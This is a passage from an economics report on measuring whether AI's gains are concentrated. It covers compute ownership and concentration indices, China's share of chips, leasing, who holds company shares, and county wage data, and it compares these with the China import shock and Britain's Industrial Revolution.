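The stock of chips has grown so fast that any estimate of who owns what share goes out of date within months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in the first three quarters of 2026 had about as much computing power as all earlier chips combined. If the top five bought 61% of the new chips, ten points below their share of the total at the end of 2025, they would now own 66% of the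 total.

Google's share is particularly uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in a single quarter of 2026. That is half the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted every TPU up to that point as Google's, but Anthropic planned to buy a large number directly in 2026.

### How much is in China

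Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15%, mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought officially or that Huawei made, end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Chips that customs and production data place in China, since 2022 | about 10% |
| Known clusters of AI chips, by location, May 2025 | 15% |

The first estimate is based on the owner's home country, and the other two are based on the data center's location. A data center in Malaysia that belongs to a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese only in the first row. The cluster figure, from Epoch AI, depends on which sites researchers have found. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because so much of the country's computing is undisclosed, and they left China out of their chart of planned sites.

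Smuggling accounts for part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. The world total already counts those chips under other owners, so reassigning them to Chinese companies would raise those companies' share from just over 5% to between about 6.5% and 13%. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips.

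Trade records support large estimates of chip smuggling to China. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Even so, the midpoint of the estimated range for smuggled compute is less than Oracle owns.

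Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad, which no estimate of ownership includes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds estimated Western cloud access to shipments, smuggling and domestic production and gets about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second calculation, based on how much computing China's AI companies need, gives 2.8 million. The close match offers limited reassurance because the author describes the second method as largely guesswork.

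Satellite images offer a check that doesn't depend on what companies disclose. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) uses them to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much power the building can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them showed signs of operating, such as moving fans. Cottier and Bye then worked out which Huawei chips would have been available to fill the buildings, assuming four months from sale to installation.

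Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, and even the top of the range is only about 12%. They found just two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger. But Horinger holds only about 11% of the Huawei 910C chips sold, so comparing the two countries' largest sites is a poor guide to their total compute.

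Data center construction is also an earlier indicator than chip sales. Crews began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building started running in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028. Analysts can see the shell of a data center about two years before it is in full use, but they can't see who will rent the chips.

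### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually summarize concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

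If five owners have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of the chips, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250, as concentrated as about 4.4 equal companies. If the two smallest then lease all their chips to the largest, the index by owner is still 2,250 because no chips have been sold. But the largest company now uses 55% of the chips, so the index by user is 3,025 + 625 + 400 = 4,050, as concentrated as about 2.5 equal companies.

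The merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023 treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. Both counts are above 1,800, and if the three companies had merged instead of signing leases, the rise of 1,800 points would have been 18 times the limit. Under the 2010 guidelines, the threshold for high concentration was 2,500, and a market with the same five owners would have counted as moderately concentrated.

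The real figures give equally different answers. For the owners in the table, the index is roughly 1,300, well below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading AI developers used in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
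| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Among these five, the index is about 2,220, almost the same as in the invented example. But together they used less than a third of the world's compute, so treating them as the whole market assumes that nobody else's AI can replace theirs. If the market is chip design, Nvidia's share of more than half alone adds more than 2,500 points to the index.

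The threshold was written for markets with known boundaries, and the boundaries of the compute market aren't settled yet. Meta has no cloud business, so the market for rented compute should exclude its chips. It should also exclude the compute Google and Microsoft keep for their own products. Neither company publishes how it divides its compute, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether cloud rental, internal research or the companies' own products use the most.

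### Owner, lessee or developer

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If compute became scarcer, the terms of the rental contracts would determine who captured the extra money.

A million H100s rented at $2 an hour each, the price that Epoch AI assumes, would be worth another $7 billion a year if the market price rose to $3 and the chips were busy 80% of the time. The owner would get that gain under a monthly contract, but the developer renting the chips would get it under a five-year contract at a fixed price. Cloud companies report how much revenue customers have committed to in total, but rarely the price per hour or the renewal terms, so we can't tell who gets the gain just from knowing who owns the chips and who uses them.

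Differences in how developers account for sales through cloud companies also distort counts of compute by developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic records all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing, while OpenAI before 2026 recorded 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and counts this computing toward Anthropic's total but not OpenAI's, so two developers with identical customers would appear to use different amounts of compute.

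Some companies develop models and also rent computing capacity to their competitors. SpaceX trains its own models and rents part of its capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Google also rents capacity to Anthropic. If Anthropic takes customers from Google's Gemini, Google loses sales but collects more rent, which a ranking of developers would not show. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues for analyzing the whole network of chips, cloud contracts and models, since several competing models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

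Counting compute by owner is the best starting point for an indicator of capture, because most contracts eventually expire and the owner then sets the new price. Counting by user better shows who controls the most capable AI. The main concern is ownership becoming more concentrated while developers remain numerous, because each developer would then have fewer owners to rent from when its contract ends.

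### Leases, special-purpose companies and aging chips

Legal ownership is also easy to rearrange. A technology company can set up a special-purpose company that exists only to own one data center, then sell most of that company to outside investors and lease the building and the chips. SpaceX shares ownership of Colossus 2 with investors, and Meta's planned Hyperion data center will have a similar structure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits such sites to the technology company, without applying strict legal criteria.

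A regulator that counted legal owners would get a different answer. Suppose the largest owner in the example moves 20 of its 30 points into two special-purpose companies of 10 points each and leases everything back. The index falls from 2,250 to 1,650, below the threshold, but the company still uses all the same chips.

Leasing also distorts capital spending as a measure of compute. Oracle leases its data centers and spends nearly all its capital budget on equipment. Microsoft builds more of its own data centers, so a dollar of Oracle's capital spending buys more chips. Comparing the two companies' capital budgets understates how much compute Oracle is acquiring.

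Several delays affect the figures. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not be running in a data center until weeks or months later. Epoch AI also leaves out chips that Nvidia has not yet sold, and Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Counting planned sites risks overstating capacity, since some will never open. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) deals with this by listing deployed chips, chips being installed and chips only announced separately. It counts each chip once, under its owner or operator and not its tenant.

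Older chips stay in the totals after much of their value has gone. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 Nvidia's B300 brought in most of its AI revenue and the H100 brought in less than a tenth. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a B200, which has about 2.5 times the computing power, for $3. At that B200 price, a customer who cared only about computing power would pay no more than $1.20 an hour for the H100. If rents fell to that level, the owner of a million H100s would lose 40% of its income, but its share of the world's H100-equivalents would not change. H100-equivalents also leave out improvements in memory and in the links between chips. By a newer Epoch AI measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

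### Which households own the companies

Google's and Microsoft's profits belong to their shareholders, so the last step is to identify them. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts estimate every quarter how American households' wealth is divided. At the end of 2024, the richest 1% held about half of the company shares and mutual funds that households own. The table shows how an extra $100 billion of profit would be divided among shareholders in those proportions, assuming 135 million households.

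| Households | Part of all shares | Extra profit | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | about 50% | $50 billion | $37,000 |
| Next 9% | about 37% | $37 billion | $3,000 |
| Next 40% | about 12% | $12 billion | $220 |
| Poorer half | about 1% | $1 billion | $15 |

The percentages change slowly, so they aren't an early warning by themselves. If AI doubled every company's profits and nobody bought or sold a share, the second column would stay the same while the other two doubled. The figures help identify who benefits once other data show profits rising.

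The Federal Reserve's quarterly figures on household share ownership are less current than they seem, because the division between households comes from a survey it runs every three years. Most of the movement between surveys comes from changes in asset prices. The figures also cover shares in all companies, not only those that own compute.

AI companies now make up much more of an ordinary share portfolio. The "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) account for about a third of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022, according to the British magazine Prospect. Technology shares fell steeply in 2022, so the rise would look smaller if measured from an earlier year. The seven companies' weight is also at best a loose measure of AI's share of the index, because Apple, for example, earns most of its money from phones.

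About 58% of American families owned some shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, so many workers have a stake in these companies. Whether that stake makes up for lower pay depends on its size. A worker earning $60,000 whose pay is permanently 1% lower loses $600 a year, worth about $6,000 today at a 10% discount rate. If they have $50,000 in an index fund, the fund has to rise 12% more than it otherwise would to make up the loss. If only the Magnificent Seven gain, they have to rise about 36%. A worker with $5,000 invested would need the seven to more than quadruple.

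Retirement plans also hold many shares, and who gains when those shares rise depends on the type of plan. In a 401(k), a retirement account whose value rises and falls with its investments, the worker gains. A traditional pension promises a fixed income, so if the shares held by a state teachers' pension fund double, retired teachers receive the same checks and the state can contribute less, which benefits taxpayers. At a private company with the same kind of plan, the company's shareholders benefit. The Federal Reserve lists 401(k)s and pensions separately from the shares in the table. Because 401(k)s and pensions are more evenly spread than those shares, the table overstates how concentrated the gains would be.

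Foreign shareholders are missing from it altogether. Norway's government fund, for example, has well over $2 trillion invested in thousands of companies around the world. Profits that reach it are shared widely, but among Norwegians. (Proposals for an American public fund that would own AI shares aim at something similar.)

Ownership of private companies is harder to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares in mid-2026, according to Prospect. Until a company lists, its value is an estimate based on what the latest investors paid, and its owners are mostly founders, employees, investment funds and larger companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Someone with an index fund owns a small piece indirectly, through the larger companies.

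A stock market listing would make the data on AI ownership misleading. Suppose a developer's early owners paid $200 billion for the whole company, which then lists at a value of $1 trillion, and they sell a fifth of it to the public. Index funds buy that fifth for $200 billion, and millions of savers become part owners. The early owners recover their investment, pass a fifth of the risk to savers, and still hold shares worth $800 billion. The savers paid a price that already reflected the profits investors expect, so they gain only if the company does better than that. Household wealth statistics for that quarter would show broader ownership of AI.

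## Regional wages and employment

Most jobs are tied to a place, while shareholders can live anywhere, so regional wage data can show how widely the workers' part of a productivity gain has spread. A national average can hide how concentrated the gain is. If pay rises 30% in counties with a tenth of the country's payroll and stays flat everywhere else, national pay rises 3%, which looks like an ordinary annual increase.

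California produces about 14% of US output but accounted for nearly a third of national productivity growth in 2025, according to the Governor of California's press release *Under Governor Newsom, California’s job and wage growth is outpacing the nation* (2026). Some of that gain may reach other states as cheaper products, which local wage data don't measure.

### The county wage census

The main US source of regional wage and employment data is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages*, built from the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. It covers more than 95% of US jobs, by county and industry, according to its home page. It counts filled jobs by place of work. Wages include bonuses, severance pay and stock options, and in most states they count in the quarter when the employer pays them.

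The figures for April to June 2026 came out on December 2, five months after the quarter ended. The Bureau withholds many figures because they could reveal a single employer's payroll. Lightcast's *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages* estimates that about 60% of private-sector county data is withheld, though Lightcast sells a version of the data and so has an interest in the gaps. The release for the first quarter of 2026 omits changes in jobs and pay even for Los Angeles County's information industry, which employs 184,300 people. The problem is worse for AI, since one data center company may be nearly the whole industry in a rural county. Some published figures are also estimates. According to Job Center of Wisconsin, the state fills in a figure when an employer's report is late and corrects it once the report arrives.

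State payroll estimates come out much sooner. The August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *State Employment and Unemployment (Monthly) News Release* (2026) was out by September 18. But the estimates come from a sample of employers, which makes them unreliable for small areas, and the Bureau corrects them each year against fuller records. Job postings data is available even sooner. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026), dated August 3, includes an index of Indeed's postings that runs through July. Postings don't show whether the employer hired anyone or what the job paid. Payroll companies such as ADP can report both for their own clients.

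Britain has a monthly equivalent. The tax authority and the Office for National Statistics publish the number of employees on payrolls and their median pay, down to local areas, within about six weeks. The median barely moves when a few people receive very large payouts. The series also counts people by where they live rather than where they work.

### Two measures of concentration

Take a country with a million workers in five regions:

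| Region | Jobs | Weekly wage, year 1 | Weekly wage, year 2 | Rise in total weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | $3,000 | $3,300 | $30.0 million |
| B | 200,000 | $1,500 | $1,530 | $6.0 million |
| C | 200,000 | $1,300 | $1,326 | $5.2 million |
| D | 200,000 | $1,200 | $1,224 | $4.8 million |
| E | 300,000 | $1,000 | $1,020 | $6.0 million |
| Country | 1,000,000 | $1,400 | $1,452 | $52.0 million |

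The average wage rises 3.7%, although nine workers in ten live in a region where it rose 2%.

One measure of concentration is the share of the national increase in total pay that went to the top tenth of regions by wage. Counties differ so much in size (Los Angeles has 4.5 million jobs and Alpine County, also in California, has 720) that it is better to define the top tenth by jobs, as the highest-wage regions that together hold a tenth of all jobs. Here that is region A, which received 30 / 52, or 58%, of the increase. If pay had grown at the same rate in every region, A would have received 21%, its starting share of total pay.

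The other measure is the spread of log wages, the standard deviation of the logarithm of each region's wage:

spread = √( Σ nᵢ (ln wᵢ − m)² ), with m = Σ nᵢ ln wᵢ

where wᵢ is a region's wage and nᵢ its fraction of all jobs. Logarithms make a 10% difference count the same at $1,000 as at $3,000, so an equal percentage raise for everyone leaves the spread unchanged. In the example it rises from 0.309 to 0.329.

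A single company can produce all of this. Suppose the average weekly salary in region A also rose 2%, to $3,060, and one employer then gave 1,000 engineers shares worth $312,000 each. Spread over 100,000 workers and 13 weeks, the shares add $240 a week to the average, bringing it to $3,300. Both measures are the same as before, though 99% of A's workers got the same raise as workers elsewhere.

If the company doesn't repeat the payout the next year and salaries rise 2% everywhere, average pay in A falls 5.4% and national pay grows only 0.3%. A's share of national wage growth is then about minus 390%, which is meaningless. Averaging over several years reduces the problem.

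One-time payments can sharply change a county's average wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *County Employment and Wages* (2026) reports that the largest wage gain in the first quarter of 2026 was in St. Tammany, Louisiana, where the average rose 23.4% over the year. Weekly pay in natural resources and mining there rose by $29,561, or 772%. If that accounts for the whole increase, fewer than 1,000 of the county's 97,900 workers received it, probably as a one-time payout. San Francisco had the largest fall, 9.6%, because average pay in professional and business services dropped by $2,092 a week, or 28%. Salaries don't fall that much in a year across an industry that large, so stock or bonus payments in early 2025 were most likely unusually high.

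### Pay and jobs in the AI centers

In the second quarter of 2026, average weekly wages rose 19.8% in Santa Clara County, home of Nvidia and Google, and 16.2% in San Mateo County, home of Meta. These were the two largest increases among the 376 biggest counties, according to the California governor's office. The national increase was 4.5%. However, the largest county increase is usually large. In every quarter of 2007 it was at least 22%. That spring it reached 87.3% in Clayton County, Georgia, the site of Delta Air Lines' main airport, around when Delta left bankruptcy and gave its employees cash and shares.

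The first quarter of 2026 looked quite different. The changes in the table are over the year.

| County | What it is known for | Jobs | Average weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara, CA | Nvidia, Google | +1.5% | +7.8% |
| San Mateo, CA | Meta | +0.8% | +6.1% |
| San Francisco, CA | OpenAI, Anthropic | +2.0% | −9.6% |
| King, WA | Amazon, Microsoft | −0.3% | +2.0% |
| Loudoun, VA | Data centers | +2.8% | +2.0% |
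| Licking, OH | Data centers, a chip plant under construction | +3.6% | +5.7% |
| United States | | +0.1% | +3.9% |

Multiplying each county's jobs by its average wage gives a rough version of the share measure. For the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) recorded wage increases of 31.7% in San Mateo, 13.0% in San Francisco and 11.8% in Santa Clara. These three counties had 1.4% of US jobs but received about 12% of the growth in total US pay, three to four times their share of total pay a year earlier (about 3.4%). Two quarters later they received about 3% of the growth, slightly less than their share of total pay.

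Manhattan, with 1.6% of the nation's jobs, accounted for about 10% of national pay growth in the first quarter of 2026, more than the three Bay Area counties combined. Most of that growth came from finance, where pay averaged $14,770 a week during annual bonus season. Benton County, Arkansas, where Walmart has its headquarters, had the second-fastest wage growth at the end of 2025, according to Talk Business & Politics' *Benton County wages up almost 11%, Arkansas average weekly wages up 5%* (2026). A measure of how geographically concentrated pay growth is doesn't separate AI gains from gains in finance or at Walmart.

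The Bureau's Employment Cost Index provides a check because it tracks the cost of a fixed set of jobs and leaves out stock options. In the San Jose–San Francisco–Oakland area, private employers' compensation costs rose 3.6% in the year to June 2026, against 3.3% nationally, and in the year to September both rose 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Costs in Seattle rose 4.7%. Compensation for the ordinary Bay Area job has therefore not grown much faster than in the rest of the country, and most of the 19.8% in Santa Clara is probably stock, bonuses or a shift toward better-paid jobs. The index is also published sooner, with the September figures out on November 4. But it covers only a few large metropolitan areas and, without stock options, misses part of what AI engineers gain.

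San Francisco's jobs are the bigger surprise. Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, compares three technology booms in *AI’s Role in San Francisco’s Economic Recovery* (2026):

| | 1997–2000 | 2011–2013 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area venture capital, 2025 dollars | about $130 billion | about $65 billion | $405.5 billion |
| Change in the city's tech jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
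| Change in all the city's jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |

San Francisco's last boom brought in six times as much money as the one before it, but the city lost jobs. Egan attributes this to older tech companies shrinking, probably in part because of AI, and to AI companies employing fewer people and spending more on capital. A company that raises $10 billion in San Francisco may spend most of it on chips from Taiwan and data centers in Texas. Employment has since recovered, but health care and tourism led the gains in the year to June 2026, and tech jobs grew only modestly.

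San Francisco also shows that comparing places can hide gains and losses within them. If an AI engineer receives company shares and a programmer in the same county is laid off, the gain and the loss partly cancel out in the county's total pay, while average pay among those still employed goes up.

### Data center counties

Data centers spread AI spending beyond the coasts, but most of the jobs are temporary. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that building a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 1,500 workers at its peak, while running it takes about 50.

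Loudoun County, outside Washington, has the densest cluster of data centers in the world. Its employment rose 2.8% to 214,300 in the year to June 2026, while employment fell 3.3% in Arlington, 2% in Alexandria and 1.5% in Fairfax County, as McCaffrey (2026) reported in *Employment drops but wages increase year-over-year in Arlington*. Much of the nearby decline is due to cuts in the federal workforce. The District of Columbia lost 25,704 government jobs in the year to March. Although Loudoun gained jobs, its average wage grew about half as fast as the nation's in the first quarter.

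Licking County, near Columbus, led the country in job growth in both quarters, with 4.5% in the year to June, according to Newsroom America's *Santa Clara, CA, Posts Largest County Wage Gain at 19.8%* (2026). Trade, transportation and utilities added the most jobs of any industry group there in the year to March, 677 of roughly 2,700. Warehouses and shops may matter as much there as data centers. Counties can also gain through property taxes on servers, which pay for schools and roads but don't appear in any wage data.

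### AI use by state and country

AI use is spreading faster than the financial gains from it. In September 2025 the Anthropic Economic Index, which analyzes conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant, compared each place's share of use with its share of working-age people. The ratio was 3.8 in both the District of Columbia and Utah, and 2.1 in California. Among countries, it was 4.6 in Singapore and about 0.25 in India. By January 2026 the low-use states were catching up, and Anthropic estimated that use per person could be equal across the United States in two to five years if the trend continued. The index covers only Claude, whose users include unusually many programmers.

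Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI from data on Microsoft's own products, adjusted to account for other companies' products. In the second half of 2025, that share was 64.0% in the United Arab Emirates and 28.3% in the United States, which ranked 24th. Rich countries averaged 24.7% and developing countries 14.1%. American companies own most of the leading models, though, and collect fees from users in the 23 countries that ranked higher.

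The Census Bureau surveys firms, rather than individuals, about AI use every two weeks and publishes the results by state. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) found that the national rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, and that state rates ranged from under 2% in Mississippi to about 7% in Colorado. In late 2025 the Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. The reported rate jumped by more than half within weeks, so any indicator based on the series has to restart at that point.

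### When poorer states stopped catching up

An earlier episode shows how slowly regional damage becomes visible. *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?* (Ganong and Shoag, 2017) estimates that the income gap between poorer and richer American states narrowed by 1.8% a year from 1880 to 1980, but at less than half that rate from 1990 to 2010.

A state 20% below the national average would be about 14% below it after twenty years at the old rate of convergence, and 16.7% below it at half that rate. In the first year, the two paths differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, and ordinary swings in oil or farm prices move the gap by more than that. A warning based on convergence would have taken a decade or more.

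Ganong and Shoag attribute the slowdown in income convergence between states more to housing than to technology. People used to move from poor states to rich ones, which held wages down in the rich states. As limits on building pushed up housing costs there, janitors stopped gaining financially from the move, though lawyers still did. This pattern appears to be continuing in San Francisco in 2026. Asking rents for vacant apartments rose 14% between March and July, and the San Francisco Controller's Office found no sustained increase in building permits. If wage gains from AI are concentrated in the city, lower-paid workers elsewhere will find it hard to move there to benefit from them.

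### The damage from Chinese imports

Chinese exports to the United States grew quickly from the early 1990s, and even faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Most economists expected displaced workers to find other jobs. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) showed how much of the damage had stayed local. Drafts circulated from about 2011, well over a decade after the imports began to surge.

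"The China Syndrome" divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, and gave each one a share of the growth in imports from China according to its industries. If furniture imports rise by $10 billion and a zone has 5% of the country's furniture jobs, it is assigned $500 million, or $5,000 per worker if it has 100,000 workers. Imports might also rise because American demand grew or local factories were failing anyway, so the paper used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth caused by changes in China.

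For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the fraction of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points and average weekly pay fell by about 0.8%. The furniture town in the example would lose 3 percentage points. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Pay fell mostly outside manufacturing, as people who had lost factory jobs competed for local service work. Average pay inside the factories hardly changed, perhaps because the least-paid workers were the first to go, so an indicator based on factory wages would have shown little change. In a later study, the same economists found that the hardest-hit places had still not recovered in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in import competition had leveled off.

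Missing data explains only part of the delay. The study relied on the 1990 and 2000 censuses and surveys from 2006 to 2008, but the county wage census had recorded factory jobs every quarter. Economists lacked a measure of which places were exposed, prepared in advance and checked regularly. The exposure ratings that Johnston and Makridis used provide that measure for AI.

Comparing counties will show less of the damage from language models than it did for Chinese imports, even if the damage is as large. Chinese imports hit factory towns that made the same things as Chinese factories, and most of the gains went elsewhere, to shoppers and importers. Jobs exposed to language models cluster in prosperous office cities, where many of the people who benefit also live.

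### Other causes of the same pattern

A widening gap between places can have many causes besides AI, and a change in industry mix is the easiest to mistake for an effect of AI. In the second quarter of 2020, average wages rose in 352 of the 357 largest counties, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) attributed largely to job losses in lower-paid industries. The largest rise, 22.5%, was in Atlantic County, New Jersey, where the casinos had closed. The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale in Arlington, which lost 4.5% of its jobs in the year to March 2026 while its average wage rose 8.8%.

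Higher local prices can outweigh a raise. If a San Francisco nurse earning $2,000 a week got a 4% raise, it would add $80. If the nurse also moved within the city and paid 14% more than the old rent of $900 a week, the extra rent would be $126. The whole raise would go to the landlord, and the nurse would be $46 a week worse off. Egan thinks AI's main effect on the city so far has been in housing. Wage figures for the city also conflict. PNC's *Regional Economics Analysis* (2026) reports that San Francisco wages fell 3.2% in 2025, while the county wage census showed a 13.0% increase for the third quarter of that year. The two sources must be measuring different kinds of pay.

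Remote work makes it harder to say where a job is located. Employers may report a programmer who works from home in Sacramento at the company's San Francisco address, so wages spent in one county are recorded in another. The British data would count the programmer at home. When people shift to remote work, the two methods can show opposite trends for the same people.

Migration can change every regional average without changing anyone's pay. Suppose 10,000 people who earn $2,500 a week move from region B to region A in the earlier example. Because they earn more than B's average and less than A's, the average falls in both places, from $1,500 to $1,447 in B and from $3,000 to $2,955 in A. An analyst with only county data would report falling wages in two regions, while the national average stayed at $1,400. Distinguishing this from a real loss in pay requires records that follow the same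 people as they move, such as the Danish records that Humlum and Vestergaard used. The American wage census counts jobs, so it can't be used to make this distinction.

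## How the indicators would have performed in earlier episodes

Economists measured the damage from Chinese imports well over a decade after the imports began to surge. Checking the indicators against past periods whose outcome is known gives some idea of whether economists would notice capture any sooner. British workers may have missed most of the gains of the Industrial Revolution for decades. American pay kept up with productivity from 1947 to 1973, so any sign of capture in those years would have been a false alarm. After 2000 the American labor share fell and stayed down.

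### Britain, 1780 to 1840

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and the real wage rose 123%. The table shows the growth rates in percent a year.

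| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

On these figures, pay was flat for thirty years and lagged for another thirty. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, and did not recover until about 1900. The gross return on capital rose from about 10% a year to more than 20%.

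Allen's explanation resembles Robert Lawrence's account of the American labor share. Technology made workers more effective, but firms could not easily use extra labor in place of capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at about 0.2 in 1810, partly because every new factory job also required housing and streets. Capital became scarce and its owners received the gains. They saved about a fifth of their profits, and investing those savings eventually ended the shortage. When Allen removes population growth from the model, the pause in wage growth disappears because there are fewer new workers to equip.

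In Allen's model, working families saved nothing on average, so landlords and capitalists did all the saving, both during the pause in wage growth and in the later decades when pay kept up with productivity. An indicator based on who owned the capital would therefore have given the same warning in both periods.

### How solid the pause is

The 12% comes from a wage series by the economic historian Charles Feinstein, and other series give larger figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, lists several for 1780 to 1840:

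| Wage series | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts recalculates Allen's 46% rise in output per worker as 39%, and newer data give 38%. If Gregory Clark's wage series is right, there was no overall gap between output per worker and wages. Clark also thinks output grew more slowly than Allen estimates, which would mean that workers gained the most from the Industrial Revolution.

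Allen replies that Clark's price index improves some parts of Feinstein's and worsens others, and that even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one. Allen also rejects Clark's high estimate of national income in 1801 because it relies on rents from new leases, which rose faster than average rents during wartime inflation.

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage series, but he questions Allen's choice of prices. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, but the labor share depends on the price of what workers produce, and cotton cloth and other exports were quickly getting cheaper. Crafts's figures imply that between 1780 and 1840 wages rose about 21% when adjusted for consumer prices and 44% when adjusted for output prices. Labor's share of national income was 57% in 1780 and 59% in 1840. Capital's share did rise, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly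 at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

Crafts has the better case on the labor share, because annual data on GDP and its prices did not exist when Allen wrote. Allen's later estimates, which Crafts reports, also put labor's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. But workers' living standards did lag. Some of the gain probably went to foreign buyers of cheap British cloth, since a given quantity of British exports bought 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. A price indicator would have recorded a gain to buyers without showing that many of them lived abroad.

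### What an observer at the time could have known

Nobody in 1820 could have calculated the labor share reliably. The GDP figures that Allen used cover only five years between 1760 and 1860, and Allen interpolated the rest. Contemporary estimates of national income around 1800 ranged from £204 million to £243 million. If the wage bill was £116 million, labor's share was 57% on the lower estimate and 48% on the higher one. That nine-point gap is larger than the five-point fall between 1801 and 1841 in Allen's current-price figures.

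Engels's book came out about when pay was starting to catch up. An early version of Allen's study, *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (2005), appeared 160 years after the book.

Pay in a single trade was easier to observe. Handloom weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770 and 276 pence in 1805, after machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful. By 1830 the power loom had pushed their pay back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Falling pay in the most exposed occupation was therefore an early warning, but it came only after pay had risen steeply for decades. Pay in an occupation that AI assists today could also rise and then fall if AI later takes over the rest of the job.

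Steam power does not explain why pay lagged behind productivity in early nineteenth-century Britain. According to Crafts, it added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, but 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, when pay was keeping up much better.

### The United States, 1947 to 1973

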